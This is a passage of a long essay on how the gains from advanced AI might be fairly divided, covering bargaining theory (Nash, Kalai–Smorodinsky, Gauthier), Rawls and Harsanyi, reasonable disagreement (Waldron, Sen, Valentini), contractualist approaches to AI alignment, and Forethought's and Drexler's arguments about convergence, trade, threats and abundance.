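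Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the rejected condition with a requirement that new opportunities in a party's favour never leave it worse off, as long as the other party's best possible result stays the same. Nash's rule can violate this requirement. Suppose the best balanced plan gives A and B a utility of 75 each, and each could have 100 if the other got nothing. A new technology then makes possible a plan worth 100 to A and 70 to B. Nash's rule selects the new plan because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75. B loses 5, although the technology has raised the most B could get at almost every level of A's utility. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the parties would draw lots between the new plan and the one that gives B everything, with odds that give each an average of 76.9, so both would gain from the technology.

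When B is cautious, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A 61.8 units and B the remaining 38.2, so each gets 61.8% of its highest possible utility.

| Division | A's units | B's units | A's utility (highest 100) | B's utility (highest 10) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 354 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 | 61.8 | 6.18 | 382 |
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 5.77 | 385 |

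Each rule rests on a reason that sounds fair. One is that two people who have agreed on a split should not reopen it because an option neither of them chose is no longer available. The other is that people should not lose when the possibilities improve in their favour. But no rule can respect both reasons and also meet Nash's other conditions, so a rational person has to give up one of the two reasons.

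### Gauthier's attempt to derive morality from bargaining

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that morality is a rational and impartial constraint on self-interest. When everyone directly pursues their own interest, they often all end up worse off than they could have been. Rational people would therefore accept limits on what they do, and Gauthier thought they would also converge on one way of dividing the gains.

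The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains his principle, which he called minimax relative concession. Each bargainer first claims as much of the surplus as it could possibly have. A party's relative concession is the fraction of its claimed gain that it gives up, and the bargainers choose the division that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. In the example, A and B both claim all 100 units. Under the equal split, A would give up 50% of the utility it claimed and B only 29.3%. Under Nash's split, A would give up 33.3% and B 42.3%. If A gets 61.8 units, both give up 38.2%, and under any other split one of them would give up more. With two parties, the principle therefore gives the same answer as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

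If Gauthier was right, a bargain between rational people can also be a reasoned agreement. Each person accepts the terms for their own benefit. But each can see that they would have accepted the same principle in the other's position, so they have no grounds for calling the terms unfair.

Gauthier later changed his mind about part of this. According to Moehler's *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism* (2016), he rejected the orthodox rational-choice approach to the social contract in 2013 in favour of a revised one. Moehler agrees with him that the orthodox approach cannot justify Gauthier's principle of division. According to a review of *Rational Deliberation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gauthier's late essays argue that the orthodox theory of rational choice is mistaken and should be replaced with one based on cooperation. He still relied on reason, but he no longer thought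 it was enough for each person to pursue the most utility.

Other work supports a more modest kind of convergence, in which rational people may agree on the outcome once they have a procedure but still disagree about which procedure to use. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two players take turns proposing a division until one accepts. Fully rational players reach a single predictable division, which approaches Nash's as they become more patient. But another economist designed a game that leads rational players to the Kalai–Smorodinsky division.

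### How the baseline changes the answer

The two rules often agree, and then the disagreement point matters far more than the choice between them. In the earlier example, a joint project yields 300 units, and each party gets 50 if there is no deal. If both value every unit equally, Nash's rule divides the surplus of 200 in half, so each party gets 150. If A would instead get 150 without a deal, while B would still get 50 and the project would still yield 300, the surplus is only 100. Each party then gets 50 more than it would without a deal, which gives A 200 and B 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same split in both cases.

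In this example, A's share is always 150 plus half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. A therefore gains as much from worsening B's alternative by one unit as from improving its own by one unit. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to cases where the parties can use threats.

Advances in AI could move the baseline without any threat. Suppose a company would earn 50 units without its staff. If software learned to do most of their work, the company might earn 150 without them. It could then apply Nash's rule correctly and cut its offer to the staff from 150 units to 100. The staff could still object that nobody had agreed to let the software change their shares.

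Gauthier saw the difficulty and restricted what could count as the disagreement point. According to the blog Hands and Cities, his bargainers start from what they would have under a basic moral rule, adapted from John Locke, that forbids people to better themselves by making others worse off. This excludes extortion, because they cannot start from what they could seize by force or from the harm they could threaten. But it also means that some morality comes before the bargain, and the parties can disagree about what it requires.

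In the dispute over training data, suppose a company can earn 300 with a group of writers' texts and 50 without them. If the law lets the company use the texts without permission, it takes all 300. If the writers can refuse, and would otherwise earn nothing from the texts, Nash's rule gives the company 175 and the writers 125. Bargaining theory provides no basis for choosing between these results, because it applies only after someone has decided whether the writers have a right to refuse.

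### Choosing without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls did not think that bargaining from unequal positions could produce justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he proposed a thought experiment, the original position, in which people choose the principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not, or what they will believe about the good life. Rawls held that the principles they choose are fair because they cannot favour their own position. In his lecture *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier says that Rawls used rational choice as a tool for building a theory of justice, while he himself wanted to make morality part of the theory of rational choice.

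Rawls argued that people behind the veil would first secure equal basic liberties, including political liberties, which they would not trade for income. They would also require fair equality of opportunity, so that people of similar ability have similar prospects whatever their class or race. They would allow inequalities only if these work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, which Rawls called the difference principle.

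The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device since the 1950s and reached a different result. He reasoned that someone who knows nothing about their future position should treat every position as equally likely. A rational person would then choose the society with the highest average utility. Suppose that a society has three groups of equal size and a choice of three economic systems:

| System | Poorest group | Middle group | Richest group | Average |
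|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Moderate | 50 | 60 | 100 | 70 |
| Steep | 10 | 60 | 170 | 80 |

If people value every unit equally, Harsanyi would choose the steep system and Rawls the moderate one. Rawls replied that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning probabilities, and that because they are choosing for life, someone who ended up with 10 might be unable to keep to the agreement. Harsanyi thought this caution irrational, since a person who always guarded against the worst outcome could never cross a street. He could add that the difference principle rules out a gain of 500 for the middle group if the poorest group would lose one unit.

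Harsanyi and Rawls differ less if extra income matters less to people who already have a lot. If everyone values income at its square root, average utility is 8.3 in the moderate system and 8.0 in the steep one, so Harsanyi would join Rawls in choosing the moderate system. Neither would choose the equal system, since every group is better off in the moderate one.

### Rawls's principles applied to AI

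Rawls applied his principles to what he called the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, property law and economy. Gabriel (2022), a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that AI now belongs to this structure. Gabriel points to systems that influence who gets a loan, welfare payments or bail. These systems deeply affect people's lives, and they can make inequalities build up over time until poor people have to accept whatever terms the powerful offer.

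He concludes that an organisation that uses AI in these areas must be able to justify it with reasons that citizens with different moral beliefs could accept, and that its private goals are not enough. It should test its systems and explain them in plain language. Under the difference principle, it must also compare each system with the alternatives. If the poorest group has 20 units, a system that raises this to 22 is an improvement, but it fails the full standard if another workable system would raise it to 25.

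Gabriel argues that private development followed by redistribution is not enough, because a system's design can create inequalities of status and self-respect that money does not repair. On this view, the federal cheques that Musk prefers would meet only part of people's claim to a fair share. Gabriel also argues that citizens may be entitled to influence decisions about any technology with large enough effects, since private actors would otherwise have too much control over the future. His argument therefore covers control as well as gains, but he does not specify who should have the final say.

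The difference principle can narrow the American dispute over public stakes. At the $14 trillion valuation behind the Sanders bill, a 5% stake in the industry is worth $700 billion. A 50% stake would be worth more unless the tax reduced the industry's value by over 90%. Someone who accepts the principle and prefers the 5% stake has to argue that the loss would be that large, or that the poorest people would lose more in jobs and cheap goods than they gained in payments. These factual questions are easier to settle than a clash between ownership and equal citizenship.

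But the answer also depends on who counts as the least advantaged. Rawls applied the difference principle only within a single society. If the veil also hid nationality, the people behind it might reject a fund that pays only Americans, since they could turn out to be Kenyan.

### AI systems that act on fair agreements

Some researchers want AI systems to act on terms that the people affected could agree to. Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral differences, not to discover the true morality. This is a form of contractualism, the view that principles are justified if people would agree to them under suitable conditions.

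*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) contrasts reasoned agreement with adding up everyone's preferences. The argument for adding them up comes from a theorem of Harsanyi's. If every person and the AI system satisfy the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, people share the same beliefs about the facts, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does, then the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, and Harsanyi used the veil of ignorance to argue that they should be equal.

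Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone can put all people's values on one scale. They also warn that a single system built to optimise everyone's preferences would concentrate immense power and probably serve its creators' values. They propose that people negotiate separate standards for each role AI plays, as they already do for drivers and doctors. People who could never agree on a ranking of all possible futures might still agree that an AI assistant should not help one user harm another.

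If people cannot agree even on that, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system follow the terms they would have accepted, or that each party run its own system where this does little harm to others. These suggestions work better for an assistant's behaviour, which can differ between households, than for the division of AI profits, because two groups cannot both own the same share of a company.

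Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat the agreement that ideal bargainers would reach as the standard, and propose Nash's product of the parties' gains as one way to measure it. Because full negotiation takes a lot of time and resources, they argue that an AI system should often use a shortcut, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation. It should choose the method with the highest expected product of gains after subtracting a penalty for the time and resources the method uses.

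Unlike Nash's rule, this formula has the weakness of depending on the scale used for each person's utility. Doubling the numbers for one person's utility does not change which outcome has the highest product, but it doubles the product while leaving the penalty for reasoning the same. A system could therefore reason longer merely because someone had used a different scale, so its designers would need a reason for choosing one scale over another.

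Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could use the different methods. They wrote 240 cases about AI agents. In the easy half, a common rule gave the right answer. In the hard half, the agent had to break a rule to benefit everyone involved, for example by opening a colleague's protected file when the colleague was out of reach and would have consented. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and much worse on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method for each case wrote shorter answers than the negotiating models but longer ones than the rule-following models.

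The result is encouraging for cases in which everyone can gain, but it provides little evidence about conflicts over who gets what. The researchers decided which answers were correct by their own contractualist standard, and the hard cases depended on finding a benefit for everyone. A test of fair division would need cases in which a better result for one person means a worse one for another, and people on both sides would have to judge the model's answer.

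### How far the remaining answers differ

A familiar objection is that imaginary agreements cannot bind anyone because they are not agreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some contractarians reply that the agreement is a thought experiment for discovering what practical reason requires. This is a good reply if the thought experiment has one result, but if it has several, a party can ask why it should accept a result that gives it less than another would.

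Both methods give more than one result. In the example with 100 units and a cautious B, A gets 50 under an equal split, 61.8 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and 66.7 under Nash's. Maximising average utility would give A 75 units if each party's scale runs from 0 to 1, and 99.75 on the original scales, where B's utility never exceeds 10. Even people who accept the same principles may apply them differently. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in much of the data people use to train AI systems on human preferences, the stated principles either conflict or do not favour any answer.

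Defenders of reason can answer that most divisions are still indefensible. In *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, Rachmilevitch discusses one test, which requires that each party do at least as well as it would expect to from a coin toss for the whole pot. A would rather toss the coin than accept less than 50 units, and B would rather toss it than accept less than 25. To pass the test, A's share must be between 50 and 75, which excludes three quarters of the possible range, including the result of 99.75.

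Rachmilevitch also proves that any rule that meets certain further conditions gives each party at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs. One of these conditions limits how far a rule may depart from Nash's requirement about options that disappear. A's share would be between 61.8 and 66.7 units, a range of less than five. This is a real achievement, because parties who each began by claiming everything would have only a twentieth of the pot left to argue about. But a twentieth of a $14 trillion industry is $700 billion, and the parties could still fight hard over it.

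The range is also this narrow only for people who accept the conditions. It excludes the equal split, which many people would think the fairest. Kıbrıs notes that critics object that these rules must treat two negotiations alike if the possible utilities and the disagreement point are the same, even if B did all the work in one and none in the other. Someone who believes that contribution should count can therefore follow the mathematics and still reject the answer. Rawls's later idea of the burdens of judgment gives a reason to expect such disagreements to last even among reasonable people.

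## The case that disagreement about fair shares is permanent

Many political theorists think that people will never agree on fair shares, even if they are intelligent, well-informed and argue in good faith. Philosophers call this reasonable disagreement. These theorists conclude that a society needs some way other than argument to decide.

### Why honest people reach different answers

Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, gives the name "burdens of judgment" to the causes of disagreement between reasonable people. The book first appeared in 1993, and in it he gave up the hope that everyone in a free society would share one moral outlook. Riker (2007), in *Law and Legitimacy*, summarises six of these burdens. Suppose that Maya and Tom sit on a panel that must decide how much of a company's profit its workers should get, and that neither has any money at stake. Each of the burdens could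 keep them apart:

- Evidence is complex and often conflicts. If one study finds that profit sharing makes workers more productive and another finds that it does not, Maya may trust the first and Tom the second.
- People give different weights to the same considerations. Both may think that risk and effort deserve a reward, but Maya may count effort twice as heavily.
- Important concepts are vague. Both may want to reward contribution, yet disagree about whether the factory's cleaners contributed to its engineers' inventions.
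- People's lives affect how they judge. If Tom once lost his savings in a failed business and Maya once lost her job after 20 years, each will notice dangers that the other overlooks.
- There are often moral considerations of different kinds on both sides. The company promised its profits to shareholders, and some of its workers cannot pay their rent. A promise and a hardship have no common unit.
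- No set of institutions has room for every value. If workers can veto the closure of a factory, its owners are not free to move the work elsewhere, so the panel has to give up something worth having.

Maya and Tom could disagree for any of these reasons without either making a mistake. Riker accepts that some disagreements come from errors or dishonesty, but he thinks it is false and disrespectful to assume this about most people who disagree with us. He also points out that reasonable disagreement is a claim about what people can justify to one another. Tom may believe there is one correct division of the profit, and even that he has found it, as long as he admits he cannot prove it to Maya.

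Real disputes over money also involve self-interest. Rawls separates conflicts that come from differences in class, occupation or status from those that come from the burdens of judgment. He believed that a society could largely resolve the first kind if its citizens accepted reasonable principles of justice and knew that their institutions satisfied them, but he wrote that the burdens of judgment would always limit agreement. Replacing the shareholders and workers with a disinterested panel would therefore narrow the dispute, but Maya and Tom might still disagree.

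### Deciding without agreement

The panel must eventually decide, because the company has to do something with the money. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts his theory of politics from this combination of disagreement and urgency. Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, explains that the "circumstances of politics" are two facts about modern societies: people disagree about what to do, including about what justice requires, and they still feel the need for a common decision.

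Waldron adapted the phrase "circumstances of politics" from the "circumstances of justice", a list of conditions that David Hume and Rawls thought any theory of justice must take for granted. Moderate scarcity is one of them, since nobody would need rules for sharing goods that never ran out. Similarly, people would not need politics if they all agreed or if each of them could act alone.

Waldron argues that Tom and Maya cannot choose a procedure by asking which is most likely to give the right answer, because they would first have to settle the dispute that the procedure was supposed to settle. If Tom thinks that profits belong to shareholders, he will favour a procedure that tends to protect shareholders, while Maya will favour one that tends to help workers. Waldron concludes that people should set aside their views about justice when they choose a procedure.

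Waldron himself favours majority voting in an elected legislature. He imagines a citizen who dislikes a decision and asks why these particular people made it, and why they used that rule. A legislator can answer that the citizen took part in the election on equal terms with everyone else, and that majority voting gives each person the greatest say compatible with an equal say for others. Waldron thinks judges have no equally good answer, because voters did not choose them and nothing gives each judge a claim to an equal vote. The citizen may still think the legislature's decision unjust, but she has a reason to accept it anyway.

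### Three children and a flute

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the best-known example of this kind of disagreement in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Three children want the same flute. Anne says she should have it because only she can play it. Bob says he is poor and has no other toys. Carla says she spent months making it. None of them disputes what the others say about themselves.

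Someone who wants the most happiness might give the flute to Anne, someone who wants more equality might give it to Bob, and someone who thinks people should keep what they make would give it to Carla. Sen thought that each claim had a serious, impartial argument behind it, and that people might therefore never agree on a perfectly just arrangement.

He still thought people could reason about justice. They can often agree that one arrangement is worse than another without agreeing on which is best. For example, all three children could agree that it would be wrong to give the flute to a passing bully who only wanted to break it.

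In *Justice Is Conflict* (2000), the philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued that conflict is the normal condition of a society, and of a single mind weighing a hard choice. Ideas about what people deserve differ between cultures and will keep differing. But people everywhere have some practice of hearing both sides before they decide, and Hampshire thought this was the universal part of justice. On his view, an adult who gave the flute to Carla without letting Bob speak would treat Bob unjustly, even if Carla had the better claim.

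John Gray, another political philosopher, made a stronger claim in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He argued that genuine goods conflict and that no single ranking of them is correct, so even perfect reasoners could rank them differently. He wanted societies to aim for a modus vivendi, terms on which people with different values can live together in peace. Each side may accept the terms for its own reasons, so a modus vivendi can be a bargain.

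Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argued that a settlement resting only on the interests of individuals or groups would not last, because it depends on a lucky combination of circumstances. If one side becomes stronger, it has a reason to demand new terms. But some settlements that began this way have lasted. According to Riker, religious toleration in Europe began as a modus vivendi, after the opposing sides saw little hope of final victory.

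A greater worry is that the powerful may make peace on terms that harm people who had no say in them. In his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) recalls the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted each American territory to decide for itself whether to allow slavery, because he feared that a national policy would break up the country. Lincoln replied that a person can be neutral about slavery only if he sees nothing wrong with it. Douglas's plan might have kept the peace between white Americans, but it would have let them keep other people enslaved.

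The dispute over slavery also shows that a disagreement about justice can end. Almost nobody in the United States now defends slavery, but abolishing it took a civil war as well as better arguments.

### Whether the argument covers justice

Rawls used the burdens of judgment, such as conflicting evidence, differing experience and vague concepts, to explain why honest people disagree about religion and the good life. He hoped that they could still agree on principles of justice. Waldron objected that the burdens apply to justice as well, so we should expect honest people to disagree about taxes too.

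Sandel makes the same objection and considers the reply that people share principles of justice and differ only over how to apply them. This is plausible for free speech, since people who believe in it can still disagree about whether it protects unlimited campaign donations. It does not work for the division of wealth, because libertarians such as the economist Milton Friedman reject Rawls's difference principle itself. They think people are entitled to whatever they earn in a free market. Sandel argues that Rawls could keep justice separate from the good life only by calling their disagreement with him unreasonable.

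Sandel is more hopeful about reason than Waldron is. He finds Rawls's arguments against the libertarians convincing, and he says that the persistence of a dispute does not prove that both sides have an equally reasonable case. People cannot know whether they can reason their way to an answer until they try. This is a good objection to declaring a disagreement permanent in advance, but it is less useful to a government that has to set a tax rate this year, while libertarians still disagree.

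In *Justice and Democracy*, Valentini explains why disputes about justice are harder to settle than ordinary disagreements about facts. If friends get different totals for a restaurant bill, they can trust the one with a doctorate in mathematics. If two doctors disagree about whether a patient has flu or glandular fever, they can order a blood test. For justice, there is no agreed test or group of experts. Some would consult the Pope, others the Dalai Lama or a panel of judges, and political philosophers disagree among themselves.

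Valentini nevertheless thinks that reason can rule some arrangements out. Nobody could justify to free and equal people a society that left some of them without food, shelter, education or equality before the law. Beyond this minimum, she argues, citizens should decide democratically, because giving each of them a say is a way of treating them as equals when they cannot agree on what equality requires.

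Rawls eventually gave a similar answer. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he accepts that citizens will hold a family of reasonable conceptions of justice, of which his own is only one. Each conception guarantees certain basic rights and opportunities, gives them special priority over the general good, and ensures that all citizens have adequate means to use their freedoms. Citizens must also offer terms they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal people, and not because they are weak or have been manipulated. If everyone argues and votes this way, a law that the majority supports binds even those who think another law would be fairer.

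This reply excludes some answers that people have fought over, including slavery and a property qualification for voting. But it also concedes much of Waldron's point. Two members of the family could support very different tax rates, and people could not choose between them by reason alone. A strict libertarian, who does not think the state should ensure adequate means for anyone, would be outside the family, and he might say that Rawls had defined "reasonable" to exclude him.

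### Whether the argument defeats itself

People also disagree about procedures. Riker notes that the choice between majority and proportional voting divides honest citizens as well as self-interested parties. A panel that could not agree on the workers' share might not agree on how to vote either. If disagreement is a reason not to let any one theory of justice decide, it seems an equally good reason not to let majority voting decide.

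Hampshire could answer that people disagree less deeply about procedures. People who reject each other's religion and politics can still accept that both sides deserve a hearing. But this principle does not specify who should decide after the hearing, which is often what the parties most want to know.

Waldron's better answer is that majority voting treats every opinion equally, whereas a rule that built in one side's theory of justice would reject the other side's view in advance. Rawls adds the practical point that unanimity is rare in politics, so any workable constitution needs some form of majority or plurality voting. A community that waited for everyone to agree on a procedure would be deciding to leave existing arrangements in place.

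These answers depend on the moral premise that people's opinions deserve equal treatment. Valentini acknowledges that she assumes equal respect for persons without trying to prove it. The argument from disagreement is therefore not neutral between all moral views. It replaces a disputed theory of fair shares with a simpler, more widely accepted idea, but someone who believes that the wise or the faithful should rule can reject that idea too.

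Latham-Gambi thinks Waldron's readers pay too much attention to disagreement, and that the need to act together is more fundamental. He starts by distinguishing disagreement from conflict. Two people who both want the last biscuit are in conflict. They disagree only if each also thinks he has a right to it, because they are then applying a shared idea in different ways. For a disagreement to be political, the parties must also see themselves as members of a community with common business to settle.

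Drawing lots between two tax policies would be fair and would end the argument, but citizens could hardly regard the result as something they had decided together. Latham-Gambi argues that an elected assembly is valuable partly because it lets people, including those who voted against a law, see the law as their joint work.

Latham-Gambi supports this with *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a man who murdered his grandfather and wanted to inherit under the will. The judges agreed that justice required he get nothing, but they disagreed about what the law required. Turning to the law created a disagreement, yet they were still bound to follow it. Latham-Gambi concludes that law does not get its authority only from ending disagreements, and that people who follow a law they dislike show their commitment to governing themselves together.

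His argument suggests a way to stop the regress of disputes about procedures. People who already see themselves as one community can use their present rules to argue about new ones, as a parliament does when it changes the voting system. Latham-Gambi also gives an example of people building such a community. Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party, rejects the authority of the United Kingdom and refuses to take its seats in the UK Parliament. But since the Good Friday Agreement it has taken part in the government of Northern Ireland, which republicans and unionists can both accept for different reasons.

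The argument is weakest where people do not share a political community. A citizen of Kenya has no say in the US Congress, so when Congress decides against her interests, she has no reason to see the result as something she helped to decide.

### Three claims to the same stock

Suppose an AI company's stock is worth $900 billion. Its investors claim all of it as owners. Authors whose books trained the models claim part of it because they contributed to the models, and workers who lost their jobs to the models claim part of it because they need it. As with the flute, all three groups could be telling the truth.

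Carla had a clear claim as the only person who made the flute. Here, investors and authors can both say that they helped make the company. Suppose the models needed both the money and the books, so that the company would be worthless without either. Each group could then truthfully say that the company's whole value of $900 billion depended on its contribution, but together they would be claiming $1,800 billion.

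An equal split of the stock would give the authors $450 billion. Another way to value their contribution is to ask what they would have charged before anyone knew the company would succeed. If a million authors would each have accepted $5,000, the total is $5 billion. Both methods reward contribution, but the first gives the authors 90 times as much.

Need is just as hard to measure. A worker whose income falls from $60,000 to $35,000 a year needs $25,000 a year to restore it, but only $5,000 if the aim is to guarantee everyone $40,000. For two million such workers, the yearly cost would be $50 billion under the first standard and $10 billion under the second.

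Unlike a flute, stock is easy to divide, so the three groups could take a third each. This may be a sensible compromise, but it doesn't avoid the disagreement, because equal thirds would be fair only if ownership, contribution and need deserved equal weight. An investor might agree that society should help people who lose their jobs and still deny that they have any claim to her shares.

Rawls's later view can settle part of this dispute. Every conception of justice in the family he describes ensures that citizens have adequate means to use their freedoms, so a society following any of them could not leave the displaced workers destitute. But the government could support the workers from general taxes without changing who owns the stock. Reasoned agreement would then establish that the workers must be helped, but not that they should own any of the company.

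The outcome depends heavily on the procedure. At a shareholders' meeting, only the investors could vote. In a court, the authors might win if copyright law favoured them, but the workers' need would probably count for little. In Congress, the workers and their families might outnumber the investors. Each group therefore has a reason to prefer a different procedure, whichever is fairest. Waldron would choose Congress. His argument gives American investors a reason to accept a law they voted against, but it gives none to an author in Kenya whose books also trained the models.

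### Whether better reasoning would end the disagreement

Advanced AI might settle many disputes about jobs and prices by assessing conflicting evidence and pointing out errors in people's arguments. It is harder to say whether it would also make people's values more alike.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, argues it is unlikely that most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and also want to bring it about. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If they are right, people who agreed on nearly everything could still want futures that the others would consider almost worthless.

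People today agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence of shared values, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying people's preferences will both want to cure diseases. With far more powerful technology, the person who values pleasure might want to create minds in constant bliss with hardly any preferences, and the person who values satisfying preferences might find that future nearly worthless.

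They add that people often agree because of social or political pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move further apart as they do more. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

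Forethought gives several reasons for caution about treating the spread of democracy and equal rights as evidence that moral views improve and converge over time. These values might have spread because liberal countries won wars, or because they suited industrial economies, and neither cause is certain to continue. Past progress also depended heavily on people who could protest on their own behalf. Chickens cannot do this, and developers could design conscious AI systems never to complain.

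Superintelligent advisers, meaning AI systems far more capable than any human, would not necessarily end this disagreement. People could choose advisers that started from what they already believed, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Many would also ignore advice that seemed too strange. For example, someone buying her partner a birthday present would probably still buy it even if she suspected that, after years of ethical reflection, she would conclude that the money should go to a stranger.

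Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that even if some moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks, people might not learn them or act on them. The correct moral view might seem alien to most people. If believing it would move them to act against their own interests, they might prefer not to learn it. If it would not move them, they might learn it and carry on as before, like people who think they should give more to charity but do not.

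Suppose there are no such truths, and the best guide for each person is what they would want after careful reflection. People would have to decide how to reflect, and they might weigh their first intuitions against the simplicity of a theory differently, or differ over how far they were willing to move from their present values. Even two people who both became utilitarians might still disagree about which experiences were best and what kinds of minds could have them most efficiently.

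The essay does not rule out that many humans, AI systems and even aliens will converge on the right values. Moorhouse and MacAskill advise acting mostly as if this were true, because they think good actions would achieve more if it were. They are more sceptical of the common idea that humans would converge with one another simply because they are human.

Their argument applies only partly to fair shares. People need to share very precise values to agree on the best possible future, but not to agree on how to divide some stock. A Catholic and an atheist may both think that half each is fair, and laboratory experiments can test how often people's views on fairness converge. But the reasons reflection might move people's views further apart also apply to views about ownership and need. An investor could choose an AI adviser that started from property rights, and an author could choose one that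 started from consent. They would still lack an expert they both accept, which is what Valentini could not find.

### Trade between people with different values

Forethought places more hope in trade than in agreement. In a simple case, one person cares a lot about recycling and another about litter. If the first agrees to stop littering and the second agrees to recycle in return, both think the world is better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

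The same could happen on a vast scale. Suppose most people want a very good version of ordinary human life, while a small minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Two groups might also share the same resources. If one valued bliss and the other wisdom, they could create a society of people who were both blissful and wise.

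Trade works best when people want different things. Two groups that both value worship but believe in different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Trade would also do little for groups that each wanted to use every available resource in their own way. In the dispute over the AI company, workers who wanted a steady income could give up voting shares to investors who wanted control, but two groups that both wanted a majority of the votes could not make such a deal.

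But trade, like Nash's rule, requires someone to decide first who owns what. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that the results of trade depend on the parties' power and on their disagreement points. They also warn that if only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will hold the best values, and that a majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly.

MacAskill had earlier estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The essay's arguments led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

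Threats are one of the main reasons for this caution. Suppose one person cares a great deal about animals and another does not care about them at all. The second can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless the first hands over resources. The first person must then either risk the animals' suffering or give up resources he would have used for something good. Either way, he may think the world would have been better if the other person had never existed.

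Differences in values help people trade, because each side can gain by its own standards, but they also make threats dangerous, because one person may give up very little by doing something that another finds terrible. Forethought warns that if bad outcomes count for more than good ones, threats carried out with even a small fraction of the world's resources could destroy most of the value of the future. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they have to those who are willing. A legal system might prevent this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all sides would accept one or that it would last.

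## The case that abundance makes the division matter less

People who cannot agree on fair shares may still avoid a fight if none of them would gain much by winning it. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2018) argues that advanced AI could put the world in that position. He accepts that dividing resources is and will remain zero-sum, but claims that when the total grows enough, taking everything is worth little more than taking a reasonable share and is much riskier.

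### Drexler's argument

Drexler expects AI systems to take over more and more research and development, including the development of AI, until productive capacity grows explosively. He considers two parties, A and B, who hold one unit each. If the total rises by 50%, to three units, and A takes 90% of it, B is left with 0.3 units and is much worse off than before. If the total instead rises a thousandfold, to 2,000 units, and A again takes 90%, B has 200 units. B would still prefer an equal split, but it is 200 times as rich as before.

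Drexler calls a future "Paretotopian" if almost everyone would be much better off in it than today and almost no one would be worse off. In such a future, he says, billionaires could build starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. Many goods would also be easier to share, because any number of people can use the same software or medicine design at once.

The other half of his argument is that "greed brings risk". A party that tries to take everything provokes opposition that a smaller demand would avoid, and the conflict could destroy the gains or even the world. Each party therefore does best by seeking a division that the others find reasonably fair. Even a party that does not care about fairness can reach this conclusion, so the result would be a bargain, although its terms might closely resemble those of a reasoned agreement.

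### When it pays to grab everything

A simple model shows how much growth the argument requires. Suppose growth raises the total to *T* units. If A and B share it equally, each has *T*/2. If A tries to seize everything, it has *T* if it succeeds and its original one unit if it fails.

Drexler measures utility by the logarithm of what a party has, so every doubling counts as the same improvement. A failed grab leaves a party with one unit, which has a utility of ln 1 = 0. A grab with a chance *p* of success therefore has an average utility of *p* × ln *T*, while an equal share has a certain utility of ln(*T*/2). The grab is better only if *p* is greater than ln(*T*/2) ÷ ln *T*.

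If the total rises to 2,000, an equal share is worth ln 1,000 = 6.91 and everything is worth ln 2,000 = 7.60, so A should try to seize everything only if its chance of success is above 91%. If the total rises only to 3, the threshold is 37%.

| Total after growth | Utility of an equal share | Utility of everything | Grab pays above | Grab pays above, if every unit counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
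| 3 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 37% | 25% |
| 20 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 77% | 47% |
| 200 | 4.61 | 5.30 | 87% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 6.91 | 7.60 | 91% | 50% |

Taking everything instead of half adds ln 2, or 0.69, however large the total is. Growth raises the threshold because A has more to lose by failing. If the grab fails, A loses a gain of 0.41 when the total is three and 6.91 when it is 2,000.

In the last column, A's utility is linear, meaning that the thousandth unit is worth as much to A as the first, and the threshold never rises above 50%. At the other extreme, a party that wants nothing beyond 500 units should never try to grab a total of 2,000, because an equal share already gives it everything it wants. Drexler's result therefore depends on how quickly people's wants are satisfied, as well as on growth.

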